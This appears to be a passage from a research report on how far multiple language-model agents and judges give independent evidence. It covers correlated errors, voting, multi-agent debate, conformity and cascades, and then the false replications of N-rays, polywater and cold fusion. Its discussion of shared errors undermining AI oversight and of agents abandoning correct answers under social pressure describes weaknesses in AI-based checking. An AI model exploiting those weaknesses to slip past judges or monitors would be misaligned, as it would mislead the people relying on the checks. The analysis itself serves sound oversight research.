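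Spiro does not test for this effect, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. A model's error has two parts:

(forecast − outcome) = (forecast − best possible forecast) + (best possible forecast − outcome)

Each model's forecasting error has two parts, its own mistake and luck, and luck is the same for every model. The Brier score, which is the average squared error, was 0.084 for the human forecasters on Metaculus and between 0.16 and 0.18 for the models. Luck can account for at most 0.084, because the human forecasters were subject to it too. That is about half of the models' error variance, so if the models' own mistakes were independent, luck could still produce a correlation of up to about 0.5.

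The measured 0.77 is well above that, so the models seem to share mistakes. Subtracting the most that luck could contribute still leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes, which makes the three models equivalent to roughly 1.5 independent models instead of 1.2. Part of the remaining correlation may come from missing news, since the human forecasters could follow events while the models received only the question and some background. The estimate also assumes that the models did not already know the outcomes. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely to have leaked into the models' training data, but leaving them out barely changed the measured correlation.

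### Redundancy effectiveness

Measuring the correlation between agents' errors does not show which differences between the agents would reduce it. Nogueira and colleagues tested several differences in one experiment. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust for 224 programming contest problems. The three prompts were a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

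They then formed groups of three or five programs for the same problem and let each group vote on every test. A program or a group counted as correct only if it passed all the tests. To measure what the vote achieved, the researchers defined redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

Here R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of the voting group, and R_independent is the reliability the group would have if its programs failed independently. An effectiveness of one means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have if failures were independent, and zero means that it didn't improve reliability at all.

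For example, suppose a problem has 30 tests, and one program passes them all while the other two each fail three. One program in three is correct, so R_single is 0.33. If the two faulty programs fail independently, both fail a given test with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the group passes all 30 tests with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Voting could therefore gain about 0.41. Now suppose the faulty programs share at least one failed test in half of all such groups. R_vote is then 0.5, the gain is 0.17, and the effectiveness is 0.17/0.41, or about 0.41.

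The results for groups of three were as follows.

| Feature | Effectiveness if all three programs share it | Effectiveness if at least two programs differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Each row splits the groups by one feature without holding the others fixed, so the 0.27 is for groups whose programs came from one model but could differ in language and prompt. Using different models raised effectiveness by 0.17, while using different prompts raised it by only 0.03. The pattern was the same with five programs, and effectiveness fell to 0.24 when all five came from one model. For all twelve models, combining a model's programs with those from other models in a vote helped more than adding further programs from the same model.

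The researchers read about 650 of the faulty programs to learn why different models failed together so often. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from one misconception. The task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, which depends on how they are arranged, but the programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid. Rederivations could mislead in a similar way, because answers that differ in detail may all depend on one wrong idea.

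### Which differences help most

Other studies mostly agree with this order, but they used different tasks and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The table lists the differences roughly from least to most useful.

| Difference between the agents | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Another sample, or a higher temperature (more randomness in the output) | Kohli: nine judges counted as 2.18 at zero temperature and 2.17 at 0.5 |
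| Prompt | Nogueira and colleagues: effectiveness rose from 0.41 to 0.44 |
| Programming language | Nogueira and colleagues: effectiveness rose from 0.37 to 0.44 |
| Model | Nogueira and colleagues: effectiveness rose from 0.27 to 0.44; Fortuna and Bertalanič: thirty answers counted as 1.65 instead of 1.1 |
| Model of a very different standard | Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*: error correlation was 0.07, compared with about 0.4 among leading models |

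Changing the prompt does little to reduce shared errors, even when the prompt is meant to make a model think differently. In the contest experiment, the prompt asking for unconventional solutions produced programs whose failures overlapped about as much as those from the other prompts. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a team its own instructions, but the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, their errors became more alike, and the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges instead of 2.2. Few of these experiments tested personas, such as asking one agent to act as a statistician and another as a sceptic, but the results for other prompts suggest that a persona alone would not change much.

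It is much less clear that the models need to come from different companies. In Kohli's panel, the mean correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online products, reports a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kim and colleagues also found somewhat more agreement between models with the same developer or architecture. A second company's model is therefore a reasonable choice, but it may still make the same errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same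 wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation most, but the weaker models' votes are less accurate. Hossain and colleagues asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models alone. But a panel of three leading models was right on 93.3%, even though its effective number of judges was only 1.4.

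These experiments did not isolate the effect of different training data, which might matter a great deal. Hossain and colleagues did compare two copies of a model that differed only in the random seed used for the last stage of training. The copies had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models in the same comparison averaged 0.24. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that a different internal architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors distinctive. Both results are consistent with the errors coming largely from the training text, but neither shows this directly.

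A researcher can also give agents different evidence or require different methods, which is forced diversity in the sense of Littlewood and Miller. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that each forecasting agent should receive some documents that the others lack, in addition to those they all read. But agents with little evidence in common find it harder to interpret one another's reasoning. Different methods might help more than different models, but none of the experiments in the table compared the two.

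### Whether better models share more errors

Several studies suggest that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If so, agreement between models will become less informative as AI improves. Kim and colleagues' regression on Helm data implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with about 74% for two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average.

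Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses the probabilities that two models assign to each answer, and compares their agreement with that of two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its own group. Models made more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, compared with 0.20 among five small open-weight models.

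Nogueira and colleagues found instead that programs by stronger models had more distinctive failures. The pair with the least correlated failures was GPT-OSS, which wrote the largest number of fully correct programs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Goel and colleagues compared models with others of similar accuracy, while Nogueira and colleagues compared each model with all eleven others, most of which were weaker than the strongest few. A strong model can differ from weak models and still resemble other strong ones. Hossain and colleagues found this pattern, with a correlation of about 0.4 among leading models and 0.07 between leading and small ones. In the contest experiment, too, pairs of strong models had only moderate redundancy effectiveness. On one problem where most failures were timeouts, four models wrote 209 of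 the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. Strong models seem to differ from weaker ones partly because they avoid simple errors that the weaker ones share.

Nogueira and colleagues' measure of correlation tends to give low scores to pairs of unequal quality. Like Knight and Leveson's test statistic, the score is in standard deviations above chance. On ten tests, two weak programs that fail the same five score 3, the highest possible. Pairing one of them with a strong program that fails only one of those five gives a score of just 1, even though the weak program shares the strong program's only failure. This can't fully explain the low score for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, because that pair also had the highest redundancy effectiveness, at 0.59.

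Faulty answer keys could also explain some of the similarity between the best models, because they exaggerate error correlation most for accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of the pairs of responses in Hossain and colleagues' test, and the judges' real mistakes are independent. (The 4% is invented, since nobody knows the true figure.) Judges that differ from the key 8% of the time, like the three leading models, would have an error correlation of about 0.43. Judges that differ from it 34% of the time, like the small models, would have a correlation of only 0.02. The correlation between a leading and a small model would be about 0.09, close to the measured 0.07. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels by flipping some at random, but they report the result only for the small models, where the effect is bound to be slight.

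The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' result. It affects contest programs less, because their expected outputs come from human-written solutions that the researchers had checked.

Hard questions are another possible cause and are difficult to rule out. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how often small models failed on each item, and the correlation between leading models barely changed on one of their two datasets. But the items that small models get wrong may not be the ones that leading models get wrong, so this adjustment could miss shared errors that occur because the same few questions are hard for all the leading models.

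The safest conclusion is that a good model's errors overlap more with those of equally good models than with those of weaker ones. It is less certain that the overlap grows as all models improve, since some of the measured increase may come from faulty answer keys. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test also had a correlation of 0.60 on a second dataset, about the safety of responses, where they were right only 71% of the time. Safety judgements are partly a matter of opinion, so here too the models may have agreed with one another and disagreed with the people who wrote the key.

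### Similarity in open-ended work

Language models produce similar work even in open-ended tasks, which leave far more room for differences than multiple-choice questions do. Kim and colleagues cite two studies that show this. Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's responses do. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that code written by a language model was less varied than its training code, and that changing the prompt or temperature did not solve the problem.

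Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether similarity in open-ended writing predicts shared errors elsewhere. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them in two ways. One was by meaning, using a standard program that represents each text as a list of numbers. The other used data compression. If a compression program can shorten two texts much more when it processes them together than when it processes them separately, the texts have patterns in common. The distance between texts x and y is

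(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length and xy is the two texts joined together. It is close to zero for identical texts and close to one for texts with nothing in common.

Two texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled each text at random, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled texts. They interpret the remainder as a sign of how much the processes that generated the texts differ, although they could not observe those processes directly.

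They then tested the same models on ten sets of questions with known answers. They measured shared failure by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer, correcting for how often the other models gave each question's wrong answers. Pairs with more distinct writing patterns shared fewer wrong answers. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), and it was negative on all ten sets. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared failure.

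The effect is modest, since a rank correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank between pairs. The pairs with the most distinct patterns still failed together more often than chance, with about half the excess of the most similar pairs. But the method has the practical advantage of not requiring an answer key. A researcher choosing among several models could compare their writing on open-ended prompts and pick two that differ, though testing them on questions with known answers from the same field would be better if any are available.

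None of these experiments had agents carry out a complete research project, so predicting how often research agents will share errors means extrapolating from contest programs, multiple-choice questions, numerical estimates and short judgements. The ranking of which differences reduce shared errors most may well carry over, because changing the prompt leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, while changing the model replaces at least some of it. The sizes of the reductions are much less likely to carry over. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are clear and self-contained, and that agents which fail together on them are unlikely to fail independently on messier software. Research might be different, because its questions often leave agents to choose the data, definitions and method, and different choices could lead to different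 errors. But this helps only if the agents choose differently, and the similarity of their open-ended writing suggests that many of them would choose the same approach.

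## When agents see each other's answers: debate and conformity

Language models make many of the same errors even without seeing each other's answers. When agents can see each other's answers, they can also spread errors or correct them.

An agent conforms when it changes its answer towards other agents' answers only because they gave them. Suppose an agent adds up a bill and gets £48, then reads that two others got £52. If their working helps it find a slip in its own, it has changed its answer for a good reason. If it switches because two agents outnumber one, it has conformed. If all three made the same slip before any contact, their shared error is not the result of conformity.

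Researchers running N-version experiments forbade programmers to discuss their work. Otherwise, one person's misconception could have spread to several programs, and they could not have told whether the programmers had reached it separately. The programs still did not fail independently, and agents' failures can be even more dependent when the agents communicate.

### How multi-agent debate works

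The claim that discussion makes language models more accurate comes largely from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 can then repeat for several rounds.
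4. The most common answer after the last round becomes the group's answer.

A single ChatGPT agent got 67% of arithmetic problems right, a vote among three copies got 69%, and a debate among three copies got 82%. On school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but debate's gain over voting was about as large as the margins of error. Debate also used at least twice as many responses as the vote, so the extra computation may explain part of its gain.

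In one example of debate working well, agents had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed 225, while another calculated 595. After reading the second agent's working, the first corrected the number of rubies to 140 but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. It reached the correct total of 595 after another round. In some other cases, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have done. But Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

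Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a different method, also called "debate", in which two opponents argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The main danger here is that the judge believes the more persuasive side, rather than that the opponents conform, since they are not supposed to converge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) cites a study in which a model acting as judge often preferred a confident falsehood to a calmly stated truth.

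### Debate compared with a plain vote

Measuring what the discussion itself contributes requires comparing debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five agents on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

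The Qwen result depends heavily on one test. On arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had found a gain of 13 percentage points, the vote scored 99% and debate only 76%. On the other six tests the two were nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With Llama, the vote stayed about two points ahead when arithmetic was excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of an agent that only counts answers. The agent gives each possible answer a weight, and the probability that it chooses an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Each time it reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight. Let A be the total weight, p the share on the right answer, and n the number of answers it reads. If the agents that wrote them are right with average probability p, about np of the answers will be right, and the expected new share is

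(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

For example, an agent with a weight of 6 out of 10 on the right answer reads five answers, of which three are right on average. The expected share of its weight on the right answer is then 9/15, which is still 0.6. A particular debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but the share is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

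The calculation requires each agent's belief in the right answer to match the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds at the start for copies of one model that all see one another's answers. The more important assumption is that agents cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. The theorem therefore shows only that debate must offer more than a count of opinions, and arguments could still help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents infer an underlying concept from one another's responses and debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions.

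Choi and colleagues also changed the procedure so that an agent kept any right answer it gave. This raised the average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, but the change requires an answer key. Variants that used the majority's answer instead scored at most about 76%, slightly less than the plain vote.

Another fair way to compare debate with voting is to give both the same amount of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single agent by three to seven percentage points on three tests. On mathematics and general knowledge, debate did not do measurably better than a vote among nine separate answers from the same model, and on common-sense questions it did 2.3 points worse. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

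### Right answers lost and gained

Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions. Debate lowered the group's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. The results were worst on common-sense questions, where all ten groups lost accuracy, and best on school mathematics, where six gained. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising a reward for correct answers did not reduce the harmful changes.

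*Beyond Symmetric Agents*, by contrast, reports more corrections than harmful changes. Both results can be true, because the balance depends on how many agents start with the right answer and which agents they meet. Harmful changes can happen only to agents that have a right answer, and an agent can copy a right answer only if another agent offers it.

Neither count shows how many agents would have changed their answers anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions, then selected 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. Each agent answered these again under three separate conditions: with no new information, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. When asked to reconsider with no new information, agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept in that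 condition, 29% changed to another agent's answer in the condition where they saw only the others' answers.

| What it took to change the answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The other agents' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Their answers and reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The changes that required reasoning did slightly more harm than good. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each includes only agents that had held firm under the conditions above it. The group's first vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions, and both reconsideration and full debate raised this to 77.4%. Debate was right on 107 questions that reconsideration got wrong, and wrong on another 107 that reconsideration got right. It also used 57% more text than reconsideration.

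Agents also follow bad arguments. In a further test, Hao and colleagues showed agents a wrong answer from one other agent, on questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but wrong explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was harder to mislead, but the explanation raised its rate too, from 20% to 37%. So even when an agent explains why it switched, its reasons may be bad.

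Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured the effect of a unanimous group by scripting six other agents to give the same wrong answer before the model responded. Llama 3.1 405B then got 10% of the questions it had answered correctly alone wrong, compared with 24% for GPT-4o and 40% for Gemma 2 27B. The study had no control like Hao and colleagues' request to reconsider, so some of these answers might have changed even without the group.

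When the six agents had first answered several questions correctly, GPT-4o followed them into a later error 38% of the time. Trusting a source with a good record is sensible, so this is not pure conformity. In the same situation, asking models to double-check their answers reduced Llama 3 70B's error rate from 44% to 23% but raised Qwen2 72B's from 31% to 45%.

### Information cascades

When agents answer in turn, even perfectly rational ones can ignore their own evidence. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) defines an information cascade as a situation in which an agent's action does not depend on its private evidence. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) describes how a cascade begins.

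Suppose each agent has a private clue that points to the right one of two answers with probability 0.7. The first agent follows its clue, and so does the second. If they give the same answer, the third agent should agree with them even if its own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth agent knows that the third would have agreed in any case, so it also weighs only two clues against its own and agrees. Every later agent does the same. If the first two agents disagree, their clues cancel out and the next two agents are in the same position as the first two.

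The two agents that start the cascade are both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09 and both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A thousand agents in a cascade are about as reliable as a vote among five agents that have not seen one another's answers, because every agent after the first matching pair adds no information. If the agents passed on their clues as well as their conclusions, the later ones would have far more evidence.

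Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 13 models for cascades. Agents took turns recommending songs from a list of 48, and in some groups they could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The researchers compared these groups with agents of the same model that chose alone. When the counts were visible, some songs gained a lead through early luck, and these songs differed from group to group.

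In 15 of 16 groups in an earlier experiment with people, later choices moved back towards the songs people preferred when choosing alone. The models' choices generally did not. The comparison is loose, because the people listened to music and the models read lyrics, and because taste in songs cannot be right or wrong.

Stronger models were less prone to herding, and Weng and colleagues likewise found that larger models tended to be more independent. But *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Better models therefore won't necessarily resist one another's mistakes.

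### Two right agents out of five

Suppose five agents choose between two answers. Agents A and B start with the right one, and C, D and E start with the wrong one. After each round, an agent switches if at least three of the other four disagree with it, except A, which switches only if all four do.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
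| After round 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| After round 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In round 1, A and B each face the same three opponents, but only B switches. C, D and E each have two opponents and two allies, so they keep their answers. In round 2, A is alone and switches too.

Suppose that each agent's first answer is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and that neither answer is more likely in advance. Someone who takes the final answers for five separate derivations will be 98.6% confident in them, since

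0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.986

But under this rule, the agents always end up unanimous for whichever answer had the majority at the start. The final agreement shows only that at least three agents started with that answer, which justifies 84% confidence. Someone who saw the original split of three to two would be only 70% confident, because the two minority votes cancel two of the majority's, leaving one. If the first answers were correlated, as those of language models usually are, even these lower figures would be too high.

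A plain vote would have chosen the same wrong answer, but the debate removed the disagreement that might have led a researcher to look for the error.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found much the same in real debates. They ran three copies of each model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and compared debate with the same number of rounds in which the agents reconsidered alone. Debate raised accuracy over the first vote by about one percentage point for two models and by half a point for Llama, though that gain is uncertain. But the share of questions on which the agents were unanimously wrong was 3 to 7 percentage points higher after debate than after reconsidering alone. When the agents started split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

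After twelve rounds, the three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. The number of debaters that agree at the end therefore provides almost no extra evidence. This figure alone doesn't prove that debate did harm, because agents that all accept a correct proof also end up with the same answer.

### When exchange is worthwhile

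Debate can beat a vote only if some agent proposes the right answer and the group recognises it when the majority has missed it. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate requirements. Often no agent proposes the right answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 49% of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong when asked to reconsider had no correct agent to learn from. Recognising the right answer is easier when agents can check the steps, which may be why Wynn and colleagues found more gains in school mathematics than in common-sense questions.

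Exchange is also more useful when the agents have different information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* makes a theoretical argument for this: the martingale result assumes that all agents receive the same inputs, and a closed discussion among such agents cannot add information about the truth. The discussion can still help them work out what their information implies, which is all that a mathematics problem requires. But if one agent has read a document that refutes the others' answer, it should tell them.

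Honest reports of confidence could also help. If two agents are 55% sure of one answer and a third is 95% sure of the other, the pair's answer wins a vote. But if the agents' evidence is independent and their confidence is accurate, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the third agent is right. Language models may not be able to give such reports. Hao and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its output, and found only modest differences between right and wrong answers.

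Telling agents to resist influence is not a good substitute for checking. When Hao and colleagues prompted for independent thinking in the agents most likely to switch answers, the agents made fewer harmful changes but also fewer corrections, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

A researcher can keep most of the benefits of exchange by saving each agent's answer and working before the agent sees any others, and leaving them unchanged. Multi-agent debate already begins with separate answers, but the usual procedure counts only the final ones. The saved answers show how many agents reached a result without contact, and the agents can then use the discussion to find mistakes.

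An agent that switches should identify the step it now believes was wrong, and someone should check that step, because the agent's own account is not enough. Batra and colleagues interrupted Qwen agents that were about to change their answers, after the agents had read the other responses but before they had written any reasoning. In 65% of cases, the agents already chose the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22% when they reconsidered alone. A person, or a new agent that has not read the discussion, can rework the disputed step without knowing which answer won.

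## Results that independent laboratories confirmed and that were false

Several laboratories confirmed each of three results that nearly all scientists now reject: N-rays, polywater and cold fusion. Scientists who try to confirm a colleague's result usually know what the colleague found, so they know which reading would count as a success. They often copy the original method too, though they may work in another country with their own equipment. An AI agent told to reproduce a published number is in much the same position.

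### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He claimed that the rays, though invisible, slightly brightened a small electric spark or a faintly glowing screen. The claim was plausible at the time because physicists had recently discovered X-rays and several other kinds of radiation.

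Hines reports in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* that at least 30 papers confirmed n-rays within a year. Eventually about 120 scientists claimed in some 300 articles to have detected them. Most of the confirming laboratories were in France. Lord Kelvin in Britain and Otto Lummer and Heinrich Rubens in Germany tried to detect the rays and failed.

The observers who confirmed Blondlot's result mostly used his method, which was to sit in a dark room and judge by eye whether a dim light had become brighter. Someone who knows when a barely visible light should brighten can easily imagine that it does. The false confirmations arose because each new observer made the same kind of subjective judgment with the same expectation.

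The believers also blamed failures on the observer. When the American physicist Robert W. Wood visited a laboratory to see the rays and noticed no change in the spark, his hosts told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. Disqualifying everyone who fails to see the rays guarantees that the remaining observers will confirm them.

Expectation could also influence the photographic evidence for N-rays, although photography seemed to be a separate method that didn't depend on anyone's eyesight. The spark looked brighter in pictures taken with N-rays than in pictures taken without them. Wood's September 1904 letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints, describes how the experimenters made these pictures. They built up both images in alternating five-second exposures, moving the plate holder by hand and knowing which image should be brighter. An extra quarter of a second on that image each time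 would give it 5% more light. The spark's brightness also fluctuated by about 25%.

Wood's most famous test concerned a prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer located the bright and dark parts of the spectrum by moving a thin line of luminous paint across it. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer continued to find them in the same places. Wood carried out several other tests:

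- He asked the observer to say when his hand was blocking the rays. The answers bore no relation to what his hand was doing.
- He turned the prism to the left or the right and asked which way it faced. The experimenter and his assistant were wrong in all three trials.
- He replaced a steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays, with a piece of wood of the same size and shape. The observer still noticed the effect.

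Three trials are very few, and someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight. But anyone who could really see the spectrum should have gotten all three right.

Hines quotes the historian M. J. Nye, who found that the French Academy of Sciences received only one more confirming account in the following years. In 1907 the French writer Piéron published an analysis of the episode, which The Spectator (1907) welcomed as a French admission that British and German critics had been right.

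### Polywater

In 1961 Nikolai Fedyakin, a physicist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, found that water that had condensed inside very narrow tubes was thicker than ordinary water, froze at a lower temperature and boiled at a higher one. Boris Deryagin, a leading surface chemist in Moscow, took up the work, and researchers in Britain and the United States later made the substance too. An American group found that its infrared spectrum, the pattern of infrared wavelengths it absorbs, did not match that of ordinary water. They suggested that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, and called the substance polywater.

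Unlike the N-ray observers, these researchers relied on instruments that worked. Laboratories in different countries got similar readings because their samples contained similar impurities: dissolved salts, silica from the tubes and traces of organic matter. Together, these impurities explained the strange properties. Salt, for example, lowers the freezing point of water and raises its boiling point.

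Contamination mattered so much because the samples were tiny. A column of water one centimetre long in a tube a hundredth of a millimetre wide weighs about 0.8 micrograms. A tenth of a microgram of salt would make it about three times as salty as seawater.

Each laboratory could contaminate its own polywater samples in much the same way, because all of them used narrow tubes that were hard to clean and people had to handle the equipment. This common-mode error came from the procedure, so the laboratories didn't have to share a contaminated bottle. Some laboratories failed to make polywater, but the cleanest workers would get the least of it, so a failure could easily look like a lack of skill.

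Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories collected his sweat after a game of handball and found that its infrared spectrum closely resembled polywater's. When chemists repeated the original experiments with very clean glassware, the strange properties disappeared. By 1973 even Deryagin had accepted that impurities had caused them.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at around room temperature. Fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. They had passed an electric current through heavy water to move the deuterium it contains, a heavier form of hydrogen, into a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than chemistry could explain, as well as neutrons and tritium, which fusion produces.

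Positive reports soon followed. New Energy Times' *1989 DOE Cold Fusion Review Archive* lists some that reached a panel advising the US Department of Energy. These included reports of excess heat from Texas A&M University and Oak Ridge, and of neutrons from India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. Some groups withdrew their claims. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that they had detected neutrons, then found that their detector was responding to heat.

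The groups that reported heat used similar cells and had similar opportunities for error. A cell's excess heat is usually a small difference between two larger quantities:

excess heat = heat measured − (electrical power supplied − power carried away by gases)

The last term is there because the current splits some of the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which carry energy away if they escape. Suppose a cell receives 5 watts and the experimenter calculates that the gases carry away 1.5, leaving 3.5 watts of heat. If a fifth of the gas recombines inside the cell, it releases 0.3 watts there, and the cell seems to produce nearly 9% more heat than it should. A thermometer near a hot spot can cause a similar error.

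Other researchers identified an error in one team's claims about a related system, nickel heated in hydrogen. To calculate heat from the radiation of a hot surface, experimenters need to know its emissivity, which is how strongly it radiates compared with an ideal surface at the same temperature. *Photon radiation calorimetry for anomalous heat generation in NiCu multilayer thin film* (2023) reports that Valat and colleagues found that errors in emissivity had made the team overestimate its excess heat at least tenfold. Nobody has found a single error that explains every positive report on cold fusion, and there may not be one.

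Most physicists turned against cold fusion within weeks. Caltech researchers criticized the claims at a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May 1989. *Reading the ERAB report again* quotes the Department of Energy panel's finding that some laboratories had found excess heat, usually intermittently, but that most results were negative. Laboratories that found heat did not find matching quantities of neutrons or tritium. In ordinary deuterium fusion, one watt of heat comes with nearly a trillion neutrons per second, enough to endanger anyone in the room.

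Worledge (1990), in *Technical Status of Cold Fusion*, acknowledged that many laboratories had reported positive findings, but noted overwhelming negative evidence from groups that were often just as experienced. Nobody had produced a procedure that other groups could follow to get the same result.

Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that scientists rejected cold fusion too quickly. They acknowledge that they are not detached observers, since some of them work in the field. They mainly argue that the early failed experiments were not replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to repeat their work. They also cite a report that Fleischmann and Pons claimed to find heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes, whereas a well-known test at MIT used only one electrode.

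If these figures are right, the MIT result was weak evidence against cold fusion. If cold fusion is real but only 10% of electrodes produce it, a laboratory that tests one electrode has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and it would have to test 29 to have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.953). But the argument about missing details applies equally to the confirmations. If a laboratory had to improvise the experiment, its positive result was no more a replication than another laboratory's negative one. Messinger and colleagues quote one researcher who recalls that groups reporting positive results had mostly developed their own versions, and another, Michael McKubre, who knew of only one exact replication, from 1996. It was positive, but the effect was by far the largest when the cell was boiling, which is also when it was hardest to be sure how much heat had left.

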